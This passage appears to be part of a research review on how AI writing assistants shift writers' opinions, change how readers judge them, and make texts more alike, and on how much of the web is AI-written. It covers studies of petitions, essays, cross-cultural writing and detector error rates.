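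These are small changes for a group in which 37 of 47 people said they had used the suggestion. Of those 37, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase, so a count of copied phrases would miss most of the influence. The study is too small to settle much. Complete answers also always came with the analytical task, so either the format or the task could explain the difference between the two conditions. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven people who had used outside tools, who were probably among the most willing to reuse AI text. Reuse is likely to be much higher when the tool supplies a finished draft to publish, as it did for the employers in Wiles and Horton's study.

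### How readers see the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports studies using ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT with no added slant. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their views. A model then wrote its own paragraph based on the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

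Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience can't explain this preference. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions when they used AI (by 4.5 points), more confident (by 7.8) and more informative (by 23.4). They also came across as more optimistic, less angry and better educated. The changes were largest, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales, when the model had only the numerical rating. They averaged 4.8 points when it rewrote the person's full paragraph, so rewriting changes how readers see the writer less than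 drafting does, but it still has an effect.

Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer but mostly objected to seeming more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them that AI tends to have such effects did not reliably change how often they edited its text or preferred it to their own. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help either. The added extremity fell by about half when the system generated several drafts and picked the one that a separate model predicted would distort the stance least. But these drafts also seemed less confident and less clear, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

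The altered impressions may affect what readers do. In a game with real money, readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to people whose paragraphs were AI-assisted. In another test, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. Both effects were largest where the AI changed readers' impressions most. But the AI also changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so part of these effects may come from better writing.

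### Do ordinary assistants change opinions too?

The opinion experiments differed from everyday use of commercial assistants in ways that probably enlarged the effect. In the 2023 study, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. Suggestions ran to at least two sentences, whereas Gmail's Smart Compose offers only a short phrase. The repeated hidden instruction also kept the model from following the writer's own view, which an ordinary autocomplete would often do. Participants were paid to write a few sentences with little at stake, and the researchers chose the topic partly because opinions on it are not too entrenched. The concern about topic applies less to the 2026 experiments, which included the death penalty. Bhat and colleagues think more neutral tools may well interrupt writers too, but that the persuasive effects may depend on the slant.

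Ordinary models have slants of their own. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) gave eight models writing requests on 212 political issues, without asking for a particular stance. The requests were adapted from those of real users, such as "write a blog about". A model had a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts took the same stance, including a neutral one. Every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues and consistently took a side on 111 of them. Few people would want a model to be neutral on some of these issues, such as domestic violence. The researchers had data on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them.

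A model's default stance matters most when the writer doesn't specify one. When the request named a side, GPT-4o-mini wrote for that side on 79% of the issues for positive requests and 93% for negative ones. But it often added a point for the other side, and stronger default stances were harder to change.

The models in *IssueBench* date from 2024 and behaved almost identically, but newer ones seem to differ more. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in that year's Swedish election. GPT had a clear tendency on 79% of the issues, nearly always a neutral one. Grok argued only in favor of the proposal on 50 issues, but this does not place it on the left or the right, because the proposals pointed in different political directions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated models' answers to political questions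 from Reddit users. Liberals gave every model except Grok higher average approval than conservatives did. That study covers answers to questions, and a model may lean differently when it drafts text for someone else to sign.

A biased draft changes public text only if writers keep the bias. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* with 100 Americans who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them could use an unmodified GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and about half of those 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also said that their essays sounded less like them, though they were just as satisfied with the result. However, they chose to rely on the model, and people with weaker opinions may be more likely to make that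 choice.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, in some cases asking only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The revisions tended to make the essays more favorable to the technology. But no student reviewed these edits, and some would presumably have caught such a reversal.

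Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy use of AI made essays more neutral, but in the work on readers' impressions, AI made UK writers seem more extreme. The instructions may explain the difference. The UK writers had told the model their position, so it could state that position more forcefully. Someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness without taking a side may get the model's default, which is neutral on many contested issues. If so, the same tool could make some people's opinions sound stronger and others' more neutral, depending on how much they write before they ask for help.

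No one knows how long any change in attitude lasts. The 2023 survey came directly after the writing task, and Dolan reports that the 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects. The second experiment recorded opinions weeks before the session but did not follow people for weeks after it. Neither team has tested whether daily use would increase the shift or whether people would learn to resist it. A lasting change would affect what people later write alone, which would still count toward the human share, whereas one that fades within hours would affect little beyond the texts they write with the assistant.

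## How texts by different people become more alike

People who use the same model often see similar suggestions, which could make their texts more alike. Researchers have looked for this effect in essays, stories, petitions and scientific papers. Most found it, but its size depends heavily on how much of the final text the model writes and how the researchers measure similarity.

### Measuring similarity

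Researchers usually start by turning each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The model has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even if they share few words. Each list works like the coordinates of an arrow (a vector), and two texts count as similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For embeddings a and b,

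cosine similarity = (a1b1 + a2b2 + a3b3 + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings often have 3,072 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Texts at (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

For a group of texts, the researcher calculates the similarity between every pair and takes the average, called the mean pairwise similarity. This average depends on the embedding model and on the subject, since two petitions resemble each other more than a petition resembles a recipe. Comparisons between groups therefore have to use the same task and the same embedding model.

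Some studies count the phrases that several texts share, or sort the texts by main idea and count the groups. Others measure how varied the vocabulary is within each text, which doesn't show how much the texts differ from one another. A thousand copies of an essay with a varied vocabulary would score high on this measure even though they are identical.

### Early experiments with essays and stories

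For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) collected 300 short essays from 38 freelance writers, on ten topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could press Tab to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay, but they could reject every suggestion.

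The writers took about a third of their text from whichever model they had, but only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to a list of key points and scored the word overlap between lists from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 (a difference that could be due to chance) and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The rise with InstructGPT is small, but other measures also showed greater similarity. At one setting of a measure that groups similar key points, 94% of points were distinct in the unaided essays and 88% in those written with InstructGPT.

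Post-training seems to explain the convergence. InstructGPT's five continuations overlapped with one another almost twice as much as GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11), so different writers were choosing from a narrower range. Sharing a model did not by itself make the essays converge. The phrases writers typed themselves were as varied as those in the unaided essays, which suggests that the convergence came from the inserted text. However, Padmakumar and He could compare the writers' own key points only between the two AI groups, so they would have missed any influence that both models had. Bhat and colleagues did find such an influence in their logs, where suggestions affected the topics people wrote about in their own words.

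*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes a second experiment, which separated ideas from wording. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. All of them wrote their stories themselves.

Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story seemed) by 9.0%, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories spanned only about 8 points, so these increases equal roughly a tenth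 of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the tool but readers as a group get a narrower set of stories.

The ideas all came from one model with one set of instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with plots from ten AI personas and concluded that the convergence may come from deploying AI uniformly rather than from AI itself.

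### The Change.org natural experiment

The petition site Change.org provides evidence from real public writing. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a whole petition from a short description of the cause. After months of testing, the tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October, and it reached Australia about ten weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and used the delay in Australia to estimate the tool's effects.

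Corpus and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method behind the Firefox estimates:

effect = (change in the countries with the tool) − (change in Australia over the same weeks)

If average similarity rose by 0.060 in the three countries and by 0.005 in Australia (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be the difference, 0.055. The effect of text that people pasted in from ChatGPT should cancel out, because such text appeared in both groups.

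As with Firefox, the estimate depends on both groups otherwise following similar trends, and several checks support that assumption. The two groups followed parallel trends for more than a year before testing began, and their use of outside chatbots was similar. The gap in writing style also narrowed once Australia got the tool in late December. Adding New Zealand, India and China as comparison countries gave consistent results. An event that changed only Australian petitions during those ten weeks could still distort the estimate.

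The median length of the petitions rose by 55 words (95% confidence interval 49 to 62) from about 110. The language became about one and a half school grades harder. In titles, the most frequent verbs had been "stop" and "let", and words like "implement" and "establish" became much more common. The vocabulary within each petition became more varied, but the petitions became more like one another. The mean pairwise similarity of petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.055 (0.051 to 0.059) from a baseline of 0.583, or about 9%.

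This is the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. By December, about 60% of petitions in the countries with access came from the tool, according to a detector that Corpus and colleagues built to recognize its output. The similarity analysis was not part of their preregistered plan, though its result is far too precise to be chance. Part of the rise may come from length, since a longer petition has more room for standard parts, such as an appeal to the reader to sign.

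The tool does not seem to have helped the petitions succeed. The share reaching ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (1.55 to 7.74), on a site where only 28% of petitions reach ten. The share with a comment in the first 30 days, the registered main outcome, fell by 1.11 points, which could be due to chance. The number of people writing petitions stayed the same, so an influx of weaker writers can't explain these results. By contrast, offering a draft brought in many extra posts on the job site that Wiles and Horton studied.

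Corpus and colleagues also followed 2,642 people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another after. The share of their petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell from 30% to 25%. But people who had the tool for both petitions also did worse the second time, so the tool may explain only part of the fall. Possible reasons for the tool's effect are that the AI drafts lacked local knowledge, readers suspected AI, or writers felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. The data do not show whether the greater similarity itself put readers off.

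### Writers in India and the United States

Convergence could remove differences between groups of people as well as between individuals. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival or holiday, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favor either culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food task and always Christmas for the festival task.

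The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same task was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Texts also became more alike within each country, by d = 0.26 among Indians and d = 0.33 among Americans. These are all small effects by the usual convention. Even with the largest, many pairs of texts written with AI were less alike than a typical pair written without it. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as separate observations when all of them came from 118 people.

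Agarwal and colleagues compared texts when only one group had used AI, to see which group's writing moved toward the other's. AI suggestions moved Indians' writing toward that of unaided Americans (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing toward that of unaided Indians (d = 0.12). This fits the paper's argument that the model shifts writing toward Western styles, but the difference between two such small effects is weak evidence for it. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the model (53% against 42%), which could have moved their writing further even if the model's style were equally distant from both groups' styles.

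### How convergence grows with adoption

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has the tool with a group in which nobody does. On a real platform, some people use it and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the cases in between. It measures diversity as the average difference between two texts picked at random, where the difference is one minus their similarity:

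D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

Here x is the adoption rate, the share of people who write with AI. D_H is the average difference between two texts that people wrote alone, D_A is the average for two texts that people wrote with AI, and D_HA is the average for one text of each kind. The weights are the chances of drawing each kind of pair. For example, if 60% of people use AI, the chance that both texts in a random pair were written with AI is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

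Suppose D_H is 0.60, D_A is 0.40 and D_HA is 0.58. These three values are illustrative and don't come from the study. They describe a tool whose texts resemble each other fairly closely but differ from human texts almost as much as human texts differ from each other. The adoption rates of 17% and 60% match the share of cover letters that came from Freelancer.com's tool and the share of petitions that came from Change.org's.

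| Adoption rate | Pairs in which both used AI | Diversity D(x) | Average loss of difference when one more person adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| 17% | 3% | 0.589 | 0.047 |
| 60% | 36% | 0.518 | 0.116 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.400 | 0.180 |

The last column shows why the loss per added user grows. When one more person starts using the tool, the average difference between their text and a non-user's falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, while the average difference between their text and another user's falls from 0.58 to 0.40. The first adopters have almost no other users to resemble, so they reduce diversity very little. At 60% adoption, most of the other texts come from users, and each new user reduces diversity by almost six times as much as the first adopters did. At 17% adoption, the group has lost only about 6% of the diversity it would lose if everyone used the tool. A platform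 that checked for convergence at that stage might find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that wider use would be harmless.

With similarity measures of this kind, the loss per user could stay constant as adoption grows, but it cannot shrink. Diversity can still rise at first if texts written with AI differ from human texts more than human texts differ from one another (D_HA greater than D_H). In that case the first users add variety, and diversity falls only later, if at all.

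The same formula gives a rough estimate of how alike the AI petitions on Change.org were. Suppose that 60% of petitions were written with the tool and that an AI petition resembled a human one as much as two human ones resembled each other. The whole rise of 0.055 would then come from the 36% of pairs in which both petitions used AI, and their average similarity would be 0.583 + 0.055 / 0.36, or about 0.74. Similarity would therefore have risen much more among the AI petitions than across the site as a whole.

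The formula treats the texts of non-users as fixed, but people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) cites research that found words typical of chatbots also spreading in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. If non-users pick up the same habits, D_H would fall as well, and long-run forecasts based on the formula would understate the loss.

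### Who writes the final text

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work between a person and a model. Participants proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example about why stars might be disappearing one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words. The researchers collected about 50 texts for each combination of eight tasks and eleven ways of working, about 4,400 in all. Separate raters judged their quality.

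Diversity fell most when the final text was the model's answer, which represents people who copy without editing. This option also took the least effort and raised average quality the most, so individual users have good reason to choose it. Diversity fell less when a person edited the model's draft or the model edited a person's draft, but it was still lower than when people worked alone.

Diversity also depended on who supplied the ideas and who wrote the text. When the model supplied ideas and people wrote, diversity was higher than without AI for the hypotheses and only slightly lower for the stories. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote, diversity was lower on both tasks. The small drop for stories fits Doshi and Hauser's result, since their participants also received ideas and wrote the text themselves. These findings suggest that a tool that fills the text box with a draft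 will cause more convergence than one that offers a list of points, even if both use the same model.

Three human judges confirmed the pattern for hypotheses in a separate check with GPT-5.4 by sorting batches of 20 answers into groups that expressed the same or nearly the same hypothesis. Answers from people working alone fell into 7.5 groups on average, copied AI answers into 1.8, and answers people wrote themselves from the model's ideas into 7.7. The embedding measure had a correlation of 0.98 with these counts over ten batches. A count of distinct two-word phrases, which measures only wording, ranked the batches much less reliably.

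Nguyen and colleagues also increased diversity by replacing the single model with a random choice among five, each told to answer from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen persona. For copied answers, this recovered diversity equal to 44% of the human-only level for hypotheses and 46% for stories. The personas accounted for more of the gain than the extra models did. In some of these mixed settings, diversity peaked at partial adoption, as the formula allows when AI texts differ enough from human ones. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), rewarding originality also made AI-assisted texts more varied, though still less varied than texts by people alone.

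Nguyen and colleagues also tried to predict a tool's effect before its release. They treated each text written with AI as if it came either from the model alone, with probability λ, or from a person alone. λ therefore represents the model's influence, and it was higher when the model produced the final text. Under this assumption, a tool that many people use lightly can have the same effect as one that few people use heavily. A forecast based only on the adoption rate differed from the measured diversity by 0.031 on average. Adding information about the model's output and influence reduced the error to 0.016.

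The researchers built the adoption curves by mixing texts from people told to use AI with texts from people who had no AI. Real users choose whether to use it, and those who accept help may write differently from those who refuse. In a smaller test with hypotheses, 50 people per setting could choose, and between 50% and 67% accepted the help. The resulting diversity was within 3 percentage points of the prediction in all three settings. This result supports the method for short creative tasks, but people may behave differently in long chatbot conversations or when they write for a real audience.

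### Where convergence is weak or absent

Kosch and colleagues conclude that writing in papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, did not become more uniform after chatbots became widely available. They analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. The first papers that authors could have written with these chatbots appeared in 2024. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, words grew longer and the text became harder to read, but a standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19%, and sentence lengths within a paper varied as much as before.

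The vocabulary result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because a model can give every writer a richer vocabulary while giving them all the same one. On Change.org, vocabulary also became more varied within each petition while the petitions grew more alike. AI suggestions raised the variety of words in the Indian participants' texts to the level of the Americans'.

A better test is whether different papers share phrases. For each year, Kosch and colleagues drew random sets of 25 papers and calculated what share of the distinct four-word phrases in their first 2,000 words appeared in at least two of the papers. From 2009 to 2020 the share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41%. It was higher in every year from 2021 to 2025, reaching 0.45%, before falling to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three years too early for chatbots to have started it, and it disappeared when their use was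 probably at its highest. So if AI made the phrasing of these papers more alike, the effect was small and did not last.

One possible reason is that the phrases typical of AI change quickly. The word "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Authors may have learned to remove it, or newer models may use it less. Use of "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23. Texts from the same year may therefore have more word choices in common than texts from different years.

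The CHI study has no control group. The conference published almost twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2023, its authors and subjects changed, and a word limit replaced the page limit in 2021. Any of these changes could have hidden some convergence or produced the earlier rise. Researchers have to make an original contribution to get a paper accepted, so they have less freedom to publish a draft as it stands than someone writing a petition. The study compared phrases and style, so it can't show whether the papers' ideas became more alike.

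### Style and content

Embeddings respond to both how a text is written and what it argues, so the rise in similarity on Change.org does not show how much the petitions converged in their wording and how much in their reasons and demands. Other studies have tried to separate the two.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment mostly measured content, since the model supplied plots and people wrote the sentences. The sorting of hypotheses by human judges also measured content, and it showed a severe loss from copying. The leave request in Agarwal and colleagues' study is informative about style because everyone had roughly the same thing to say. A simple program that guessed each writer's country from the email was right 83% of the time without AI suggestions and 60% of the time with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the writers who had suggestions, so very little of the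 difference between countries was left. However, this test used only one email per person.

The same study shows signs of a change in content, but the numbers are small. No Indian participant writing without suggestions chose sushi as a favorite food, while three writing with them did. Christmas was the favorite festival of 3 out of 24 without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them, which is nearly the same share. The clearest changes were in the details. One person who wrote about the Indian festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Texts written with suggestions more often mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit many festivals.

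Style can also converge while content becomes more varied. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays in three ways. They asked it simply to improve the essay, asked it to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, or invited it to rewrite the essay in its own way. A second model, GPT-5, then scored all the essays on several qualities.

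The variance in scores for cohesion, or how well an essay's parts connect, fell by 68% to 78%. After the plain request, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. But the essays came to differ more in how many viewpoints they considered, except after the request for counterarguments, which hardly changed the spread. The depth of the arguments became more uniform after the plain request and the free rewrite, but much less uniform after the request to strengthen the argument.

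Two essays can be equally cohesive and disagree about everything, so similar scores do not show that the texts are similar. A model also did all the scoring, and no student reviewed the revisions. Still, the results suggest that the instruction behind a "rewrite" button could determine which differences between writers remain. Kosch and colleagues report that a much larger analysis by Sourati and colleagues, covering 880,000 texts, also found that language models made writing more uniform in style, while its core content stayed the same.

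## How much public text is written with AI, and how much defaults could change it

Four studies from 2026 put the AI share of public text at between 10% and about 50%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 23.6% of the pages a web crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or revised. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of substantial AI use on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the AI share of newly published websites at about 35% by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, found in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-written.

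The numbers differ mainly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All crawled English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
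| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and list articles | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

### New text and standing text

A crawl includes both old and new pages, and pages from before chatbots contain almost no AI text, so they lower the overall share of pages with AI text. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 pages from the July 2026 crawl. Of these, 10% showed signs of AI, but the share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. If those dated pages were typical of all pages published since the release, and older pages had no AI text, only about 29% of the pages in the crawl (0.10 / 0.35) would be newer than ChatGPT.

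The dated pages may not be typical, though. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% comes from fewer than 1,500 pages. Dolezal and colleagues report the same figure for new websites, but the two cover different periods. Theirs is for the first half of 2025, while Pew's dated pages run from late 2022, when AI text was rare, to July 2026.

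The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of standing text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Over nearly the same second period, Graphite found no growth among new articles, with 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Both can be right. If half of all new text is AI-written, it keeps raising the AI share of an older and mostly human stock:

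annual rise in standing share = r × (AI share of new text − AI share of standing text)

Here r is the fraction of standing pages that new ones replace each year. For English-only pages, the standing share averaged about 9% in the first period and 24% in the second. Graphite's figures suggest that the share among new articles averaged very roughly 35% and then 50%. The gap between the two shares was about 26 points in both periods, so if r were constant, the standing share should have grown equally fast in both. Instead, its growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

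So replacement at a steady rate does not explain the acceleration. Pages may have turned over faster, owners may have rewritten old pages with AI, or AI use may have kept rising in kinds of text Graphite leaves out, such as product and service pages. I think the last explanation is the most likely to matter for writing tools, but none of the studies tests it.

Graphite suspects that the plateau happened because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search. Evidence from another search engine, Bing, weighs against this explanation. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that for 43.8% of 10,000 how-to queries run on Bing in 2025, at least one of the top ten results led to a site made up almost entirely of AI text. Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than others.

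### What each study counts as AI text

Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or edited its text, so their figure is close to 100% minus the human share. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted. Dolezal and colleagues judge each page by its longest paragraph. He and Govindan classify whole sites and deliberately count a site as human if people wrote its pages and a model polished them.

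Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that mixed authorship makes the line between AI and human articles less clear than Graphite's figures suggest. In the study, GPTZero classified only 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. Either few people combine their own writing with a model's, which seems unlikely given the experiments on writing tools, or detectors tend to classify mixed texts as simply AI or human.

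The choice of pages affects the estimate as much as the definition does. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of what the crawler captured, and removed menus and other repeated material. Longer pages contain AI text about twice as often as short ones (30.2% against 15.2%), so dropping the shortest pages raises the overall share. They calculate that without this filtering and cleaning, the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures, which is much closer to Pew's 10% but still above it.

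Pew Research Center's stricter cutoff probably explains part of the remaining gap. Both teams used Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores the degree of AI involvement. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT at Pew's cutoff, and 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 at the cutoff Visokay and colleagues chose. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more pages written only partly with AI.

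### How detector errors change the estimates

Suppose a detector catches a fraction c of the pages with AI text and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human ones. If p is the true AI share, the share it flags is c × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

On a standard test collection of English text, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated texts (c = 0.72). If it also wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written texts (f = 0.045), a flagged share of 25% would mean a true share of about 30%, and a web with no AI text would still have a flagged share of 4.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true share of about 14%, so the flagged share is too high below that level and too low above it.

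The error rates also vary widely by type of page. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language, apparently because site templates triggered it. In languages other than English, it caught only 36% of AI texts in the one test collection available. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated false positives separately by language, length, type of web address and number of links, using 30 crawls from before 2022, in which nearly every flag must be a mistake. They also added a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model.

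Their result has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the uncertainty. After 2021, nobody knows which pages people wrote, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' accuracy shifted once, after 2021, then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Assuming no shift gave 27.7% but fit the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data which of the two assumptions about drift was better.

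The studies' agreement is also weaker support than it appears, because all four used a detector from the same company, Pangram. Binoculars added little to the main estimate because it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The best reassurance is that Graphite also ran detectors from two other companies and found a similar trend with each. Each of the three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 5% of the articles that Graphite generated with each of three recent models. But Graphite did not test articles that a model drafted and a person then edited, which are the typical result of using a built-in drafting tool.

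### Where AI text is most common

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two least-linked tiers, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

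Those two tiers account for only slightly more of the growth than their share of the pages, which is 70.5%. The AI share rose by 24 points within them and by 16 points in the rest.

The share varied more by type of address and by language. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses, and 32.8% on English-only pages but 17.0% on pages with no English. Wikipedia's new articles also contained relatively little AI text in the only estimate cited here, which is now old. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, and they flagged just over 5% of new English articles.

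Money seems to explain some of the pattern. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, on 79.6% of the sites made up mostly of AI text and 59.9% of other sites. In an extreme case, 18 sites sharing one advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs, each site under a single invented author. An owner who produces text on that scale has already decided to use AI, so a writing tool's default would make little difference. But the mostly-AI group also includes the sites of many plumbers, clinics and other small businesses, whose owners might well accept whatever draft their website software offers.

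### Variety, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web changed as AI text spread. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they measured how much AI text a sample of new pages contained and compared it with other properties of the sample. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more often positive in tone (0.56). They found no reliable link with factual errors, similarity of style, the number of outgoing links or repetitiveness.

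Monthly correlations of this kind are weak evidence of cause, because anything else that rose steadily over those years would also correlate with AI text. Comparing AI and human pages directly helps somewhat. The average similarity between two AI pages was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for two human pages, and AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. But AI-heavy sites are more often commercial, and commercial pages tend to be positive whoever writes them. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare AI and human pages of the same type.

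Even if AI caused the whole difference in similarity, its effect on the web's overall variety would be small so far. When 35% of pages contain AI text, both pages contain it in about 12% of random pairs. If pairs with one such page are as alike as pairs with none, average similarity would rise by only about 0.002.

The tests that found no effect were not very sensitive. With about 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and the correlation for style was 0.24. The style measure compared three-character sequences, which also depend on a page's subject. For accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five pages, or fewer than eight pages per month of data, so the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. Among Americans in the team's survey, 83% agreed that individual styles were disappearing, and 75% agreed that they were encountering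 more false information.

### Website builders and social networks

None of these estimates measures how much text exists because of a default. A detector cannot distinguish text drafted with a site's own writing tool from text pasted in from a chatbot, or show what the user would have written under another setting. The closest evidence comes from platforms with built-in drafting tools.

Website builders matter because their customers' text usually goes straight onto the public web. To test their detection method, He and Govindan created sites with the AI builders from Wix and B12. They entered a site name and short descriptions, and the software wrote the pages and blog posts. In April 2025, the method detected nearly all of these sites. Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, and the method then detected none of 67 new sites, although Pangram's commercial detector identified all of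 them.

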